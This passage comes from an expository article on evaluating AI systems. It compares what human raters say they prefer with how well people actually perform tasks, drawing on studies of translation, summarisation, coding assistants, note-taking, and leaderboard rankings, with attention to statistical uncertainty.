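| Meaning, single sentences | 103 | 19 | 86 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 74 | 22 | 104 |
| Better English, single sentences | 66 | 36 | 106 |
| Better English, whole articles | 44 | 57 | 99 |

Raters judging meaning favored the machine when they saw single sentences and the human translator when they saw whole articles. Excluding ties, the human translator's win rate rose from 46% to 58%, a change of about 2.5 standard errors. The machine's lead on single sentences was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.244), so the evidence supports only a shift from no clear preference to a preference for the human translation. Raters judging the quality of the English preferred the human translation in both cases, by a wider margin for whole articles.

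The results for individual translators make a reversal look even less likely. The sentence totals for meaning come from only two of the four translators, because the other two had already seen some of the sentences in the full articles. Neither of these two switched from preferring the machine translation to preferring the human one. One slightly preferred the machine translation in both conditions, by 59 to 42 on sentences and 26 to 24 on articles. The other was evenly split on sentences, 44 to 44, and preferred the human translation by 25 to 10 on articles.

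Läubli and colleagues explain how context can expose an error. One article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees one sentence may accept any of these names, but a reader of the whole article will notice that they don't match. The extra text lets raters see a fault that was already in the translation, whereas the coffee drinker's blood pressure changes what a good output would be.

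### Crowd workers and professional translators

A follow-up, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), examined the choice of raters and how reference translations are made, as well as the effect of context. All three can change at once. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues re-evaluated translations from the 2020 competition of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. In the official evaluation, crowd workers had compared each Chinese-to-English translation with a human reference, without seeing the Chinese, while researchers and translators had judged the English-to-German translations against the English source.

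Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors they found, up to five per segment, which is usually a sentence. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor ones, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. The researchers also collected ordinary scores on a 0 to 6 scale from crowd workers and a separate group of professionals. These are some of the resulting ranks.

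| Translation | Official ranking | Crowd scores | Professional scores | Professional error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P (paraphrased) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

*Ranks are out of ten, except for the official Chinese-to-English ranking, which had nine entries.*

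In the official Chinese-to-English ranking, the human translation came last, below eight machine systems. When professionals marked the errors in each translation, it beat all eight, with an average penalty of 3.62 points per segment compared with 5.03 for the best machine. Human P, a German translation that linguists had reworded as much as possible, rose from last place to third, also ahead of every machine.

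The official ranking and the error marking used different questions, response formats and raters, and for Chinese they also gave raters different texts to compare against. The 0-to-6 scores help to separate the effects of these differences. Crowd workers and professionals both gave these scores with the source and the rest of the document visible, but only the professionals put every human translation above every machine translation. The order hardly changed when professionals marked errors instead of giving scores. In English to German, two machine systems with nearly equal scores swapped places, and in Chinese to English the error marking only separated two systems that had tied. Most of the disagreement about human and machine translation therefore came from the change of raters rather than the change in how they recorded their judgements.

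The crowd workers' scores don't show a strong preference for machines, though. For Chinese to English, all ten entries averaged between 4.83 and 5.11, and the human translation in seventh place was 0.08 points behind the leader. The professionals gave that human translation 4.29 and the best machine 4.03. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to check, which would explain why they gave the freely reworded Human P low scores. Even with the source and the surrounding sentences, the crowd workers didn't recognise that a less literal translation was also correct.

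## Comparing what people prefer with how well they perform a task

When instructions ask raters to imagine a task, such as monitoring the news, the raters have to predict which summary would help with it, and the evaluator never finds out whether they were right. Extrinsic evaluation tests usefulness directly by having people do the task with the output and recording how quickly and accurately they work. Intrinsic evaluation asks people what they think of the output itself. In experiments with programmers, students and people solving quiz questions, the help that people liked better was often no more useful than the alternative, and in one case it was probably less useful.

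### Analysts sorting news articles

In May 1998 the US government completed SUMMAC, the first large evaluation of automatic summaries that the systems' developers did not run. It was part of TIPSTER, a research programme on text processing. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes how 51 professional information analysts tested summaries from 16 systems. In one task, analysts read a description of a topic, then either a full article or a summary, and decided whether the text was relevant to the topic. The organisers checked each decision against an earlier judgement of the full article. They measured accuracy with an F-score, which is 1 if analysts find every relevant article and wrongly accept none. After each decision, analysts said whether the text was intelligible.

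| What analysts read | Seconds per decision | F-score | Judged intelligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 58.9 | 0.67 | 99% |
| Summary of any length | 33.1 | 0.64 | 93% |
| Summary limited to 10% of the article | 19.8 | 0.53 | 83% |
| First 10% of the article | 23.2 | 0.42 | 96% |

Summaries of any length cut the time by 44% with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The last two rows show that opinion and performance differed. Analysts found the opening of an article intelligible more often than a summary of similar length, as expected of continuous text written by a journalist. But they made significantly better decisions with the summary, which the system had tailored to the topic. An evaluator who asked only about intelligibility would have chosen the less useful text.

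Besides intelligibility, SUMMAC asked for a general opinion of each summary. Firmin and Mani's *Automatic Text Summarization in TIPSTER* describes an "acceptability" task in which analysts read 30 summaries alongside the full articles and decided whether each was a good summary.

The benefit of a summary also depended on the task. In a second SUMMAC task, analysts assigned each text to one of five topics or to none. Summaries of any length saved no time in this task, with decisions taking 43.2 seconds compared with 43.1 for full articles. The system with the highest F-score in the relevance task, from Carnegie Group and Carnegie Mellon University, tied for last place among 14 systems in the sorting task. That drop means little, because the 14 scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.54 and none of the differences was significant. The systems had also written new summaries for the second task without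 knowing the topics, so the two tasks tested different summaries.

### Three tasks with summaries of the same length

*Is Summary Useful or Not?* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) compared eight automatic summarisation systems on three tasks. BART, Pegasus and BRIO had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on CNN and Daily Mail articles with their summaries. T5 and T0 had learned summarisation among other tasks, while GPT-3 was given only an instruction. Lead-n and LexRank copied sentences from the article. Lead-n took the first few, and LexRank took those most similar to the rest of the article. The researchers kept all the summaries for a task to a similar length so that no system could score higher by writing more.

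Twenty graduate students took part. They answered four questions about each of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, chose subject tags for 100 *New York Times* articles, and rated the similarity of 100 pairs of news stories from 1 to 4. Ten students did the tagging, the similarity ratings and a set of questions based on human-written summaries. The other ten answered a second set, based on the full articles. Nobody saw two versions of the same article, and every student received the same number of texts from each system.

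| System | Answering questions | Choosing tags | Rating similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pegasus | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| T0 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Lead-n | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| BART | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| T5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-3 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| LexRank | 8 | 3 | 6 |

*Ranks among the eight automatic systems. The first column uses the questions based on full articles. The first two columns rank systems by F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, and the third by average squared error.*

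Pu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned systems have similar ranks across tasks. BRIO comes first or second every time and always beats BART and Pegasus, but GPT-3 moves the most, from seventh place on questions to first on tags (second if the human-written summaries are included). The researchers attribute this to the way GPT-3 writes in general terms. In one example, it told a story in one sentence without naming anyone, while T0 gave names, ages and dates. Readers need those details to answer specific questions but can recognise the subject without them.

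The explanation is plausible, but the results support a difference between the two systems only on the question task. Students using BRIO's summaries answered 123 of 400 questions exactly right, compared with 79 for GPT-3. That gap is 3.6 standard errors if the answers are independent, and somewhat less if the four answers about an article tend to be right or wrong together. For tags, the reported scores correspond to 994 correct decisions out of 1,100 with GPT-3 and 990 with BRIO, a difference far too small to put GPT-3 ahead. Even the best and worst of the eight systems are only about two standard errors apart on this task. BRIO was therefore probably more useful for answering questions, while the two were equally useful for choosing tags. The articles also differed between tasks, and those in the question task came from the collection on which BRIO was trained, so the choice of task may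 not explain the whole change in ranking.

Pu and colleagues did not ask anyone which summaries they liked, but Liu and colleagues included four of the same systems in their comparison of judging methods. In that comparison, raters who had read the CNN or Daily Mail article scored GPT-3's summaries highest, followed by BART's, BRIO's and T0's. Pu's students, given summaries of articles from the same collection, answered the most questions with BRIO's, followed by T0's, BART's and GPT-3's. The two studies used different summaries and readers, so this is only a hint that the summaries people like best may not be the most informative.

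The students' results also show that a summary can substitute well for an article in one task and poorly in another. With the full article, students answered 51% of the article-based questions exactly right in 212 seconds. With automatic summaries, they averaged 24% in just under 90 seconds. On the tag task, summaries cut the average time from 73 seconds to 29, and accuracy stayed at about 89%.

### Programmers and their assistants

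*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both preference and performance in 243 programmers, most of them computer science students, who had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Each worked either without help or with one language model, which completed code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers recorded how long each task took, how often programmers accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, and how helpful they rated the assistant on a scale from 1 to 10.

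| Model | Time per task compared with no assistant | Helpfulness rating | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 4.2 | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 3.3 | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 5.1 | 15% | 35% |

Programmers without an assistant took 400 seconds per task, so the differences in time are large. CodeLlama-34b, the larger of the two CodeLlama models, came last on all three measures of preference, but people worked faster with it than with the smaller one. In the chat version they were 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%).

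It is less certain that programmers preferred the smaller model. Neither the difference in accepted suggestions (*p* = 0.19) nor the difference in copied replies was statistically significant, and no programmer used both models, so none compared them. The safer conclusion is that a clear gain in speed did not make the larger model more popular. Preference was still of some use, since GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, including time saved.

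The programmers' comments help explain the result. More than half of those who commented on CodeLlama-34b's code completion complained that it ignored the context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong programming language. In the chat version, the larger model took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two, a delay that a rater comparing saved answers side by side would not notice. Acceptance rates can also mislead, because programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to read it more easily and then delete it. When Mozannar and colleagues checked which accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later, CodeLlama-34b did better than the smaller model.

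### The notes that students liked best

A later experiment found a larger conflict when comparing three ways of using the same model. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, had 30 students watch three short lectures and take notes with help from GPT-4o. One version of the software wrote structured notes every minute or two. Another produced brief summaries, about every 15 seconds, that students could drag into their own notes. The third supplied only a transcript. Each student used all three versions, in varying order, and took a test after each lecture.

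Students said they preferred the automatic notes because these took the least effort, but they scored lowest with them, averaging 10.28 points against 13.88 with the brief summaries. This 3.6-point gap is large, at a little more than one standard deviation. It hardly narrowed when students could consult their notes and revise their answers (12.12 against 15.29), so the automatic notes did not make up for what students had failed to learn during the lecture. One student admitted to "zoning out" while the software took notes.

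The evidence on preference is again weaker than the evidence on performance. Students rated the automatic notes significantly above the transcript for enjoyment and for how much they wanted to use them again, but their ratings of the automatic notes and the brief summaries did not clearly differ. The evidence that they preferred the automatic notes to the more effective summaries therefore comes mainly from interviews. The test measured learning, so someone who needs a record of a meeting but doesn't have to remember it might be right to choose the automatic notes.

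### Predicting which instructions will help

The raters in these experiments might have judged better if they had known what the output was for. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 126 people, 150 maths problems and 150 trivia questions. For each question, a language model wrote two plans, or step-by-step instructions, that did not reveal the answer. Most participants saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them solve the question more accurately and quickly. They then had three minutes to solve it with one of the two plans, picked at random.

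Nobody could try both plans on the same question, because they would already know the answer the second time. A plan could therefore look good just because better solvers happened to receive it. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. If person *j* has skill $\theta_j$ and question-and-plan combination *i* has difficulty $\beta_i$, the probability of a correct answer is

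$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

where $\gamma_i$ determines how sharply skill affects success. The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry model, with a person competing against a question instead of one model against another. A similar formula handled the time people took. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower difficulty was the more helpful.

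The plan most people preferred was also the more helpful for 52.0% of maths problems and 55.7% of trivia questions. Guessing would give 50%. Over all 300 questions the rate is 53.8%, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so people predicted which plan would help at best slightly better than chance.

Noise in the measure of helpfulness could explain part of this failure. On average only eight or nine people used each plan, and a new group might have found the other plan more helpful. Even a perfect judge would then score well below 100%. Balepur and colleagues avoid this problem in a second comparison. They assigned plans at random, so they could compare people who got the plan they had chosen with people who got the other one. The two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed.

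People tended to choose shorter plans and familiar methods. One problem asked for the average number of three-pointers per game by a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games, making 4 free throws and 5 two-point shots in each. One plan is to work out the season's three-pointers and then divide by 15. The other is to divide the points by 15 first, which keeps the numbers small. Most people preferred the first plan, but only 30% of those who used it got the right answer, while everyone who used the second did.

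Both plans for a question came from the same model, so the experiment did not rank models. A model whose plans were consistently clearer might still score higher on both preference and performance. But the result means that an evaluator can't assume people know what will help them, even when the question states the goal and they are about to attempt the task.

### What performance measures cost and miss

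An evaluator who measures performance doesn't have to choose between words such as "better" and "more helpful", but still has to define success. SUMMAC's analysts needed a description of each topic to judge relevance, and even with full articles, two analysts agreed only 69% of the time. A differently worded description could have changed which articles counted as relevant, and perhaps which system looked best. The evaluator must also decide how much accuracy to give up for speed. In SUMMAC's relevance task, the shortest summaries were the fastest to use but led to more mistakes than longer ones.

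Such experiments also take a lot of time and money. The SUMMAC analysts worked for 16 to 20 hours each, or more than 800 hours in total, and the study of plans cost $4,000. A rater can compare two summaries of one article in minutes, whereas a performance test usually needs different people for each version, and their differences in skill add noise. CodeLlama-34b saved programmers 64 seconds per task compared with no assistant, but even with 243 programmers the saving was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). If that is the true saving, and taking the *p*-value at face value, the researchers would have needed roughly four times as many people for a 90% chance of detecting it. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (ter Hoeve, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2020) gives the resources required as the reason that intrinsic methods are more popular.

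Speed and accuracy also leave out things that people reasonably care about. A reader may value a summary that is pleasant to read, and a programmer may prefer an assistant that interrupts less, even if neither saves any time. Enjoyment can also affect usefulness, because people stop using tools they dislike. An experiment that requires participants to use a tool for half an hour won't detect this. Balepur and colleagues similarly warn that optimising only for helpfulness could become paternalistic.

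### Imagining that you are monitoring the news

The proofreaders who ranked news summaries "assuming" they were monitoring world events were further from the task than the people choosing plans, because they didn't have to monitor anything afterwards and may never have done such work. Their answers are evidence of which summaries they expected to be useful. The experiment did not test whether those summaries would help someone notice important events sooner or miss fewer of them.

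People who imagine a use may also picture it differently from people with experience of it. In the Netherlands, ter Hoeve and colleagues surveyed 82 university students about summaries for studying. About 64 described a summary they had used, and about 14 who had not used one recently imagined a situation where one would have helped. The second group ticked more uses (3.3 on average, against 2.6) and more often chose general ones such as getting an overview. That group was small, though, and the difference in general uses was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking raters to explain their choices may not solve the problem. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which studied help with emails, the factors that people comfortable with AI said mattered to them correlated at only 0.11 with the factors that predicted their choices. For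 people uncomfortable with AI, the correlation was −0.55.

None of these experiments had the same people imagine a use for news summaries and then perform it, so the size of the error for news monitoring is unknown. But people imagining the job can easily overlook reading time. StableLM's summaries were about 70 words longer than FlanT5's. At 240 words a minute, each takes about 17 seconds more to read, or nearly half an hour more over 100 articles. The proofreaders were almost evenly split between the two models under the world-events instruction. A test with real monitoring work would let researchers measure both the extra reading time and any events that the shorter summaries left out.

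## What preference datasets and leaderboards show

When raters in one study judged the same two outputs again three days later, about a third of their choices changed. An evaluator has to rule out such inconsistency before attributing a reversal to the question. In large collections of votes, some models do swap ranks from one kind of prompt to another, in one case by well over the margin of error. But the prompts, outputs and voters all change together, so these collections can't show whether the voters were also applying a different standard.

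### The same question three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer answers that use what an assistant learned about them in earlier conversations. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on facts about the person and the other did not. Raters chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and the instructions asked for an overall preference without suggesting that personal answers were better.

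Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same output preferred again | Test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The margin of error on the overall figure is about 11 points, or larger if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. Strong preferences should be more stable than slight ones, but the 15-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors. A move to "about the same" also counted as a change, so fewer than a third of the choices may have switched to the other output.

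Some of these conditions favoured consistent answers. Participants knew what they had wanted from each question, and the researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed substantially. Raters comparing two similar answers to a stranger's question might well agree with themselves less often. But the painting specialists who judged repeated pairs changed only 7% to 22% of their answers, so no single rate applies to every task.

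Agreement of 68% is compatible with very different kinds of rater. Suppose that on each occasion a rater picks their usual favourite with probability *q*. Ignoring ties, the two answers match with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is 0.68 when *q* is 0.8. Everyone could therefore have a fairly reliable preference about every pair. But the result would be the same if raters were certain about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, since half of the coin tosses would match by luck. Repeating each pair several times would separate the two possibilities, because answers to the first kind of pair would keep favouring one output.

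In either case, this inconsistency weakens a preference without reversing it. If model A is the usual favourite for 70% of pairs and raters pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, A's expected win rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. A's expected win rate stays above 50% as long as raters pick their usual favourite more than half the time and their errors don't favour either model.

In a small sample, though, the changes may not cancel out. If 32 of 100 choices change at random, the win rate typically moves by 5.7 points. When proofreaders imagined monitoring world events, StableLM's win rate against FlanT5 fell from 54% to 47%, a change that could easily come from asking the same question twice. The rise from 21% to 69% against GPT-4 is too large to explain this way, because 32 changed choices can move the win rate by at most 32 points.

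### Different scores for the same exchange

Ghafouri and colleagues take such inconsistency as a sign that the answers developers collect for RLHF often don't reflect genuine preferences. They reanalysed two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains people's scores for chatbot answers, while PluriHarms contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a prompt is. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

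The researchers chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores, and they regard a change that large as more than ordinary noise. But if the changes are normally distributed, about a third of them exceed one standard deviation whatever their cause. A change above the threshold is big enough to matter on the scale, but it could still be noise.

A more basic problem with the PRISM rate is that the software compared the prompts, not the answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, a rater may have given different scores because one answer was better. The rate is also uncertain, since an appendix puts it at 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same level of similarity. The average difference in scores, 23.7 points, fits the appendix figure better, because if four-fifths of the differences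 were below 15 points, the rest would have to average nearly 60.

The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These cases show that large changes happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected only pairs with scores at least 15 points apart.

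Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause.

| Interpretation | Cases | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A greeting that gives a rater nothing to care about |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | An answer that could seem balanced or evasive |
| Error in carrying out the task | 4 | A high score for a reply that only repeats the prompt |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | An answer that takes a side on a political question |

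This sorting depends heavily on judgement. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in the first group, which the paper presents as support for its categories. But the researchers put cases there partly because the content seemed to offer no basis for a preference, so the pattern largely results from how they sorted the cases. Someone who scores a greeting at 10 and later at 100 may have no preference, or may first have judged how useful it was and later how polite. The scores are consistent with either explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

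### Different wordings of the same request

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers compared scores on three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. The 100 raters gave 281 pairs of scores. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these pairs and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. The results for each pair of prompts are more informative than these combined figures.

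| Prompts | Pairs of scores | Average harm scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

Individual scores for the first two pairs changed by more than 30 points about equally often. For the security prompts, the increases and decreases cancelled out in the average, as they would if raters were merely unsure. For the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points, so the wording pushed raters in one direction. One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. The wording of one referred to ignoring alarms and that of the other to maximising power output, which may have sounded more like engineering.

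This is an effect of wording alone only if the prompts are equivalent, and a single researcher decided that they were. The Goldman Sachs prompts clearly differ, since one is about executives' degrees in general and the other is about where the chief executive studied. They received the same average score because both are harmless. That leaves two pairs of prompts to test wording, and no prompt was repeated exactly to show how much the same raters' ratings would have changed anyway.

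Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people scored two pairs of reworded prompts for harm, including the pair about finding security flaws in an app. The average score moved by 17.7 points, and the change was statistically significant for one pair (*p* = 0.025) but not for the other. Two participants (about 13%) changed any score by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, because even if those two people had moved from one end of the scale to the other, the average would have moved by only 13 points if nobody else changed. The survey also replaced "How much do you like this answer?" with "How much do you prefer this response?", which is closer to the choices an evaluator faces, but the paper reports no separate result for that change.

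None of this evidence shows a ranking of models reversing. PluriHarms raters scored users' requests, not models' answers, and the repeated PRISM scores are for single answers. A question wording that lowers every model's score by 15 points leaves their order unchanged. To reverse a ranking, the wording would have to change one model's scores more than another's, and neither analysis tests for that.

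### Can better statistics or more careful raters fix this?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better noise model is not enough to handle inconsistent raters, because inconsistency with different causes needs different remedies. They agree that the Bradley-Terry model can include extra parameters for each rater and item, and that a rater who picks A 75% of the time has a weak but usable preference. In their view, an evaluator should discard answers from people with no preference, but rewrite a question whose wording sways people who do have one. The distinction is sound, but their sorting of the 44 cases shows how hard it is to apply after the fact.

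The researchers argue that individual errors may not average out in a large dataset, because they can lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

But the consistency measure may partly capture strictness. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A rater who gives nearly every prompt about child harm a score of 100 therefore counts as very consistent, while one who separates mild cases from severe ones counts as less consistent. Removing the second rater would raise the average without removing any noise. The verdicts do depend on who is rating, but the remaining raters' preferences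 may not be more genuine.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that large changes also occur among people who pass attention checks, and that how often they occur depends on the content and wording. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all the contradictions, but people can pass a check and still skim a greeting. The researchers themselves say that replies that only repeated the prompt scored highly because people didn't read them properly.

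They argue that repeating questions would not cost too much, because repeating 5% of the items adds only about 5% to the cost. They concede that human preferences may matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, but they expect people's judgements to remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They say it is still unclear how common the problem is across preference datasets and how much it affects the models trained on them.

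### When two models change places

Changes in rank between kinds of prompt are easier to establish, because leaderboards have far more votes. Besides prompt length, Avelar Menendez and colleagues studied the kind of prompt, using about 140,000 Arena votes on prompts with tags such as "code", "creativity" or "math". For ten models, they let each tag raise or lower the model's Bradley-Terry score. They then calculated 95% confidence intervals for the ranks, because a small error can change the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

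Two of the models clearly changed places between complex coding prompts and creative ones.

| Model | Rank on complex coding prompts | Rank on creative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 2 (1 to 3) | 9 (4 to 10) |
| Grok-4 | 10 (10 only) | 1 (1 only) |

*95% confidence intervals in brackets.*

The intervals for the two models don't overlap on either kind of prompt. Each interval has about a 5% chance of missing the true rank, so the chance that at least one of the four is wrong could be as high as 20%. But the ranks are far enough apart that a small error in one would not restore the original order.

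Each kind of prompt in the table combines several tags, and the result depends on the researchers' assumption that the tags' effects add up. For coding, they added the effects of six tags, including problem solving and technical accuracy. If the combined effect of all six differs from that sum, the ranks could be wrong. The creative prompts also include the tag "specificity", for highly specific requests. Grok-4 ranked first on that tag by itself, and its interval included no other rank, so its success on creative prompts may not come only from creativity.

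Most of the other differences are less certain. On prompts tagged only as code, Qwen-Max ranked first and Grok-4 fifth, but their rank intervals, 1 to 4 and 3 to 8, overlap. On prompts tagged only as creative writing, Qwen-Max ranked sixth, with an interval running from first to last place. Without the intervals, both rankings would look definite.

### The same test on a current leaderboard

On 22 November, Arena (2026) published an overall table based on 9.2 million votes and a creative-writing table based on 1.5 million of them. Here are the scores and ranks of four of the leading models.

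| Model | Overall | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,527 (1st) | 1,518 (4th) |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,512 (4th) | 1,488 (12th) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1,507 (5th) | 1,518 (3rd) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1,502 (8th) | 1,525 (1st) |

Muse Wonder is 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 in Arena's overall table but 30 points behind in its creative-writing table. On Arena's scale, that means winning 50.7% of comparisons with Claude Opus 5.5 overall and 45.7% in creative writing. In a slightly earlier version of the overall table, both models had margins of error of 6 points, so their intervals overlap heavily. Arena also reports a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could hold, given all the models' confidence intervals. In the earlier table, it ran from 1st to 8th for Muse Wonder and from 3rd to 10th for Claude Opus 5.5.

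The creative-writing table does not include margins of error, but they can be estimated from the number of votes. If about 16% of each model's votes come from creative prompts, as is usual, Muse Wonder has roughly 2,100 creative-writing votes and Claude Opus 5.5 about 2,600. In another of Arena's category tables, the same two models had 1,945 and 2,730 votes, with margins of 14 and 12 points. With similar margins in creative writing, their intervals would come close to overlapping but would not overlap. Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore probably ahead in creative writing, but it is unclear which model is ahead overall, so the data do not fully establish that the ranking reverses.

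The evidence for a change at the top of the table is even weaker. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 25 points overall and trails it by 7 in creative writing. Gemini 4 Carbon was new and had only 4,273 votes in the earlier table, so it probably had around 700 in creative writing. When Arena published margins of error for that category in March 2026, the margin for a model with 694 votes was 23 points. The 7-point gap is well within that margin, even before adding the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5.2's score.

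The overall table includes the creative-writing votes, so it resembles the creative-writing table more than a table of only the other prompts would. Comparing a category with the overall ranking can therefore hide part of the difference between kinds of prompt.

### Why the votes can't isolate the question

Qwen-Max may have beaten Grok-4 on coding prompts because it wrote better code, because people with coding problems valued correctness more than style, or because the coders who voted had different tastes from the people who asked for stories. All three could be true at once, since the votes record only the combined result, and each could be true without anyone changing their mind about the same two outputs.

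To isolate the effect of the question, an analyst would need people to judge identical outputs under different questions. Public votes contain almost no such cases, because each voter usually brings a new prompt and the models write new answers to it. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a dataset page covering 128,287 comparisons, prompts are almost never reused for different pairs of models.

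The memory study shows that answers can become less popular without any change in what raters are asked. The researchers varied how strongly they told the models to use personal facts. With cautious instructions, raters preferred the answer with memory in 43.3% of comparisons and the one without in 40.6%, a small lead that could be chance. With instructions to use memory as much as possible, the rates were 34.6% and 49.3%.

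Tags don't reveal the voters' standards either, because they describe the prompt and not the reason for writing it. One Arena user asked for five catchy brand names that combined Lego with writing a CV, and the prompt was tagged "domain knowledge", "specificity" and "technical accuracy". A user naming a real business would need only one excellent name, but someone testing whether the model could follow instructions would care more about getting exactly five. They could vote for different answers, and both votes would enter the data under the same tags.

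Recording each voter's purpose would help only partly, because people with different purposes would still write different prompts and read different answers. The experiment that gave raters information about the user avoided this problem by keeping the answers fixed.

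## Designing an evaluation when the answer depends on the question

Even with the outputs fixed, an evaluator has to decide what to ask about them. Some evaluators keep a general preference question, some state the intended use or ask about separate qualities, and some measure how well people perform a task. A buyer with one known use should usually state that use in the question, settle the question before collecting answers, and report results from any other questions separately. Automatic metrics and model judges also need testing on each question, because a metric can do well on average even if its scores don't change with the question.

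### General preference, stated use or task performance

The case for a general question is that people use the same assistant for many things, such as recipes, code and letters of complaint, often for reasons no researcher would think to list. Such a question lets each voter judge by their own purpose, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide which qualities count. The answers need not be arbitrary, either. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, a statistical model predicted listeners' overall choice between two recordings from their answers about six qualities. It was right 86.1% of the time in languages left out of its training, so listeners seem to weigh those qualities in similar ways.

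This argument is strongest when the voters are the people whose choices matter. Pooled votes reflect the voters' purposes, and a newsroom can't reweight them without knowing what each voter wanted. The argument is weaker still for hired raters, who often have no purpose of their own and have to invent one.

Stating the use removes that guesswork. Separate criterion questions also let readers with different priorities use the same data. A team that must not miss a fact would look at the results for main details, while people reading on their phones might care more about the results for unnecessary details. But the evaluator chooses the criteria and may leave out the one that matters most. Raters may also misjudge what would help with a task they are only imagining.

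Measuring performance avoids relying on raters' predictions, which were poor in the experiments with step-by-step plans. But it costs far more, and the evaluator still has to define success. A compromise is to use preferences to choose two models and then test those two on the task, though this may eliminate the most useful model if people don't enjoy using it.

### Picking the question after seeing the answers

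An evaluator who asks many questions can publish only the one that their favoured model wins. Suppose raters like two models equally and answer four unrelated questions about them. The favoured model will be ahead on at least one question 94% of the time, and significantly ahead on at least one about 10% of the time. Questions about the same outputs are usually related, which lowers these figures. But when models have different strengths, the favoured model can win a question without luck. StableLM's developer could truthfully have advertised that proofreaders preferred its summaries to GPT-4's for capturing the main details, and left out the other three questions.

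An evaluator should write down the main question, the outputs to be rated, the analysis and the decision rule before seeing any of the raters' answers, and then publish the result for every question asked. This is better than asking only a general question, which would hide any real reversal and still let the evaluator choose convenient articles or raters.

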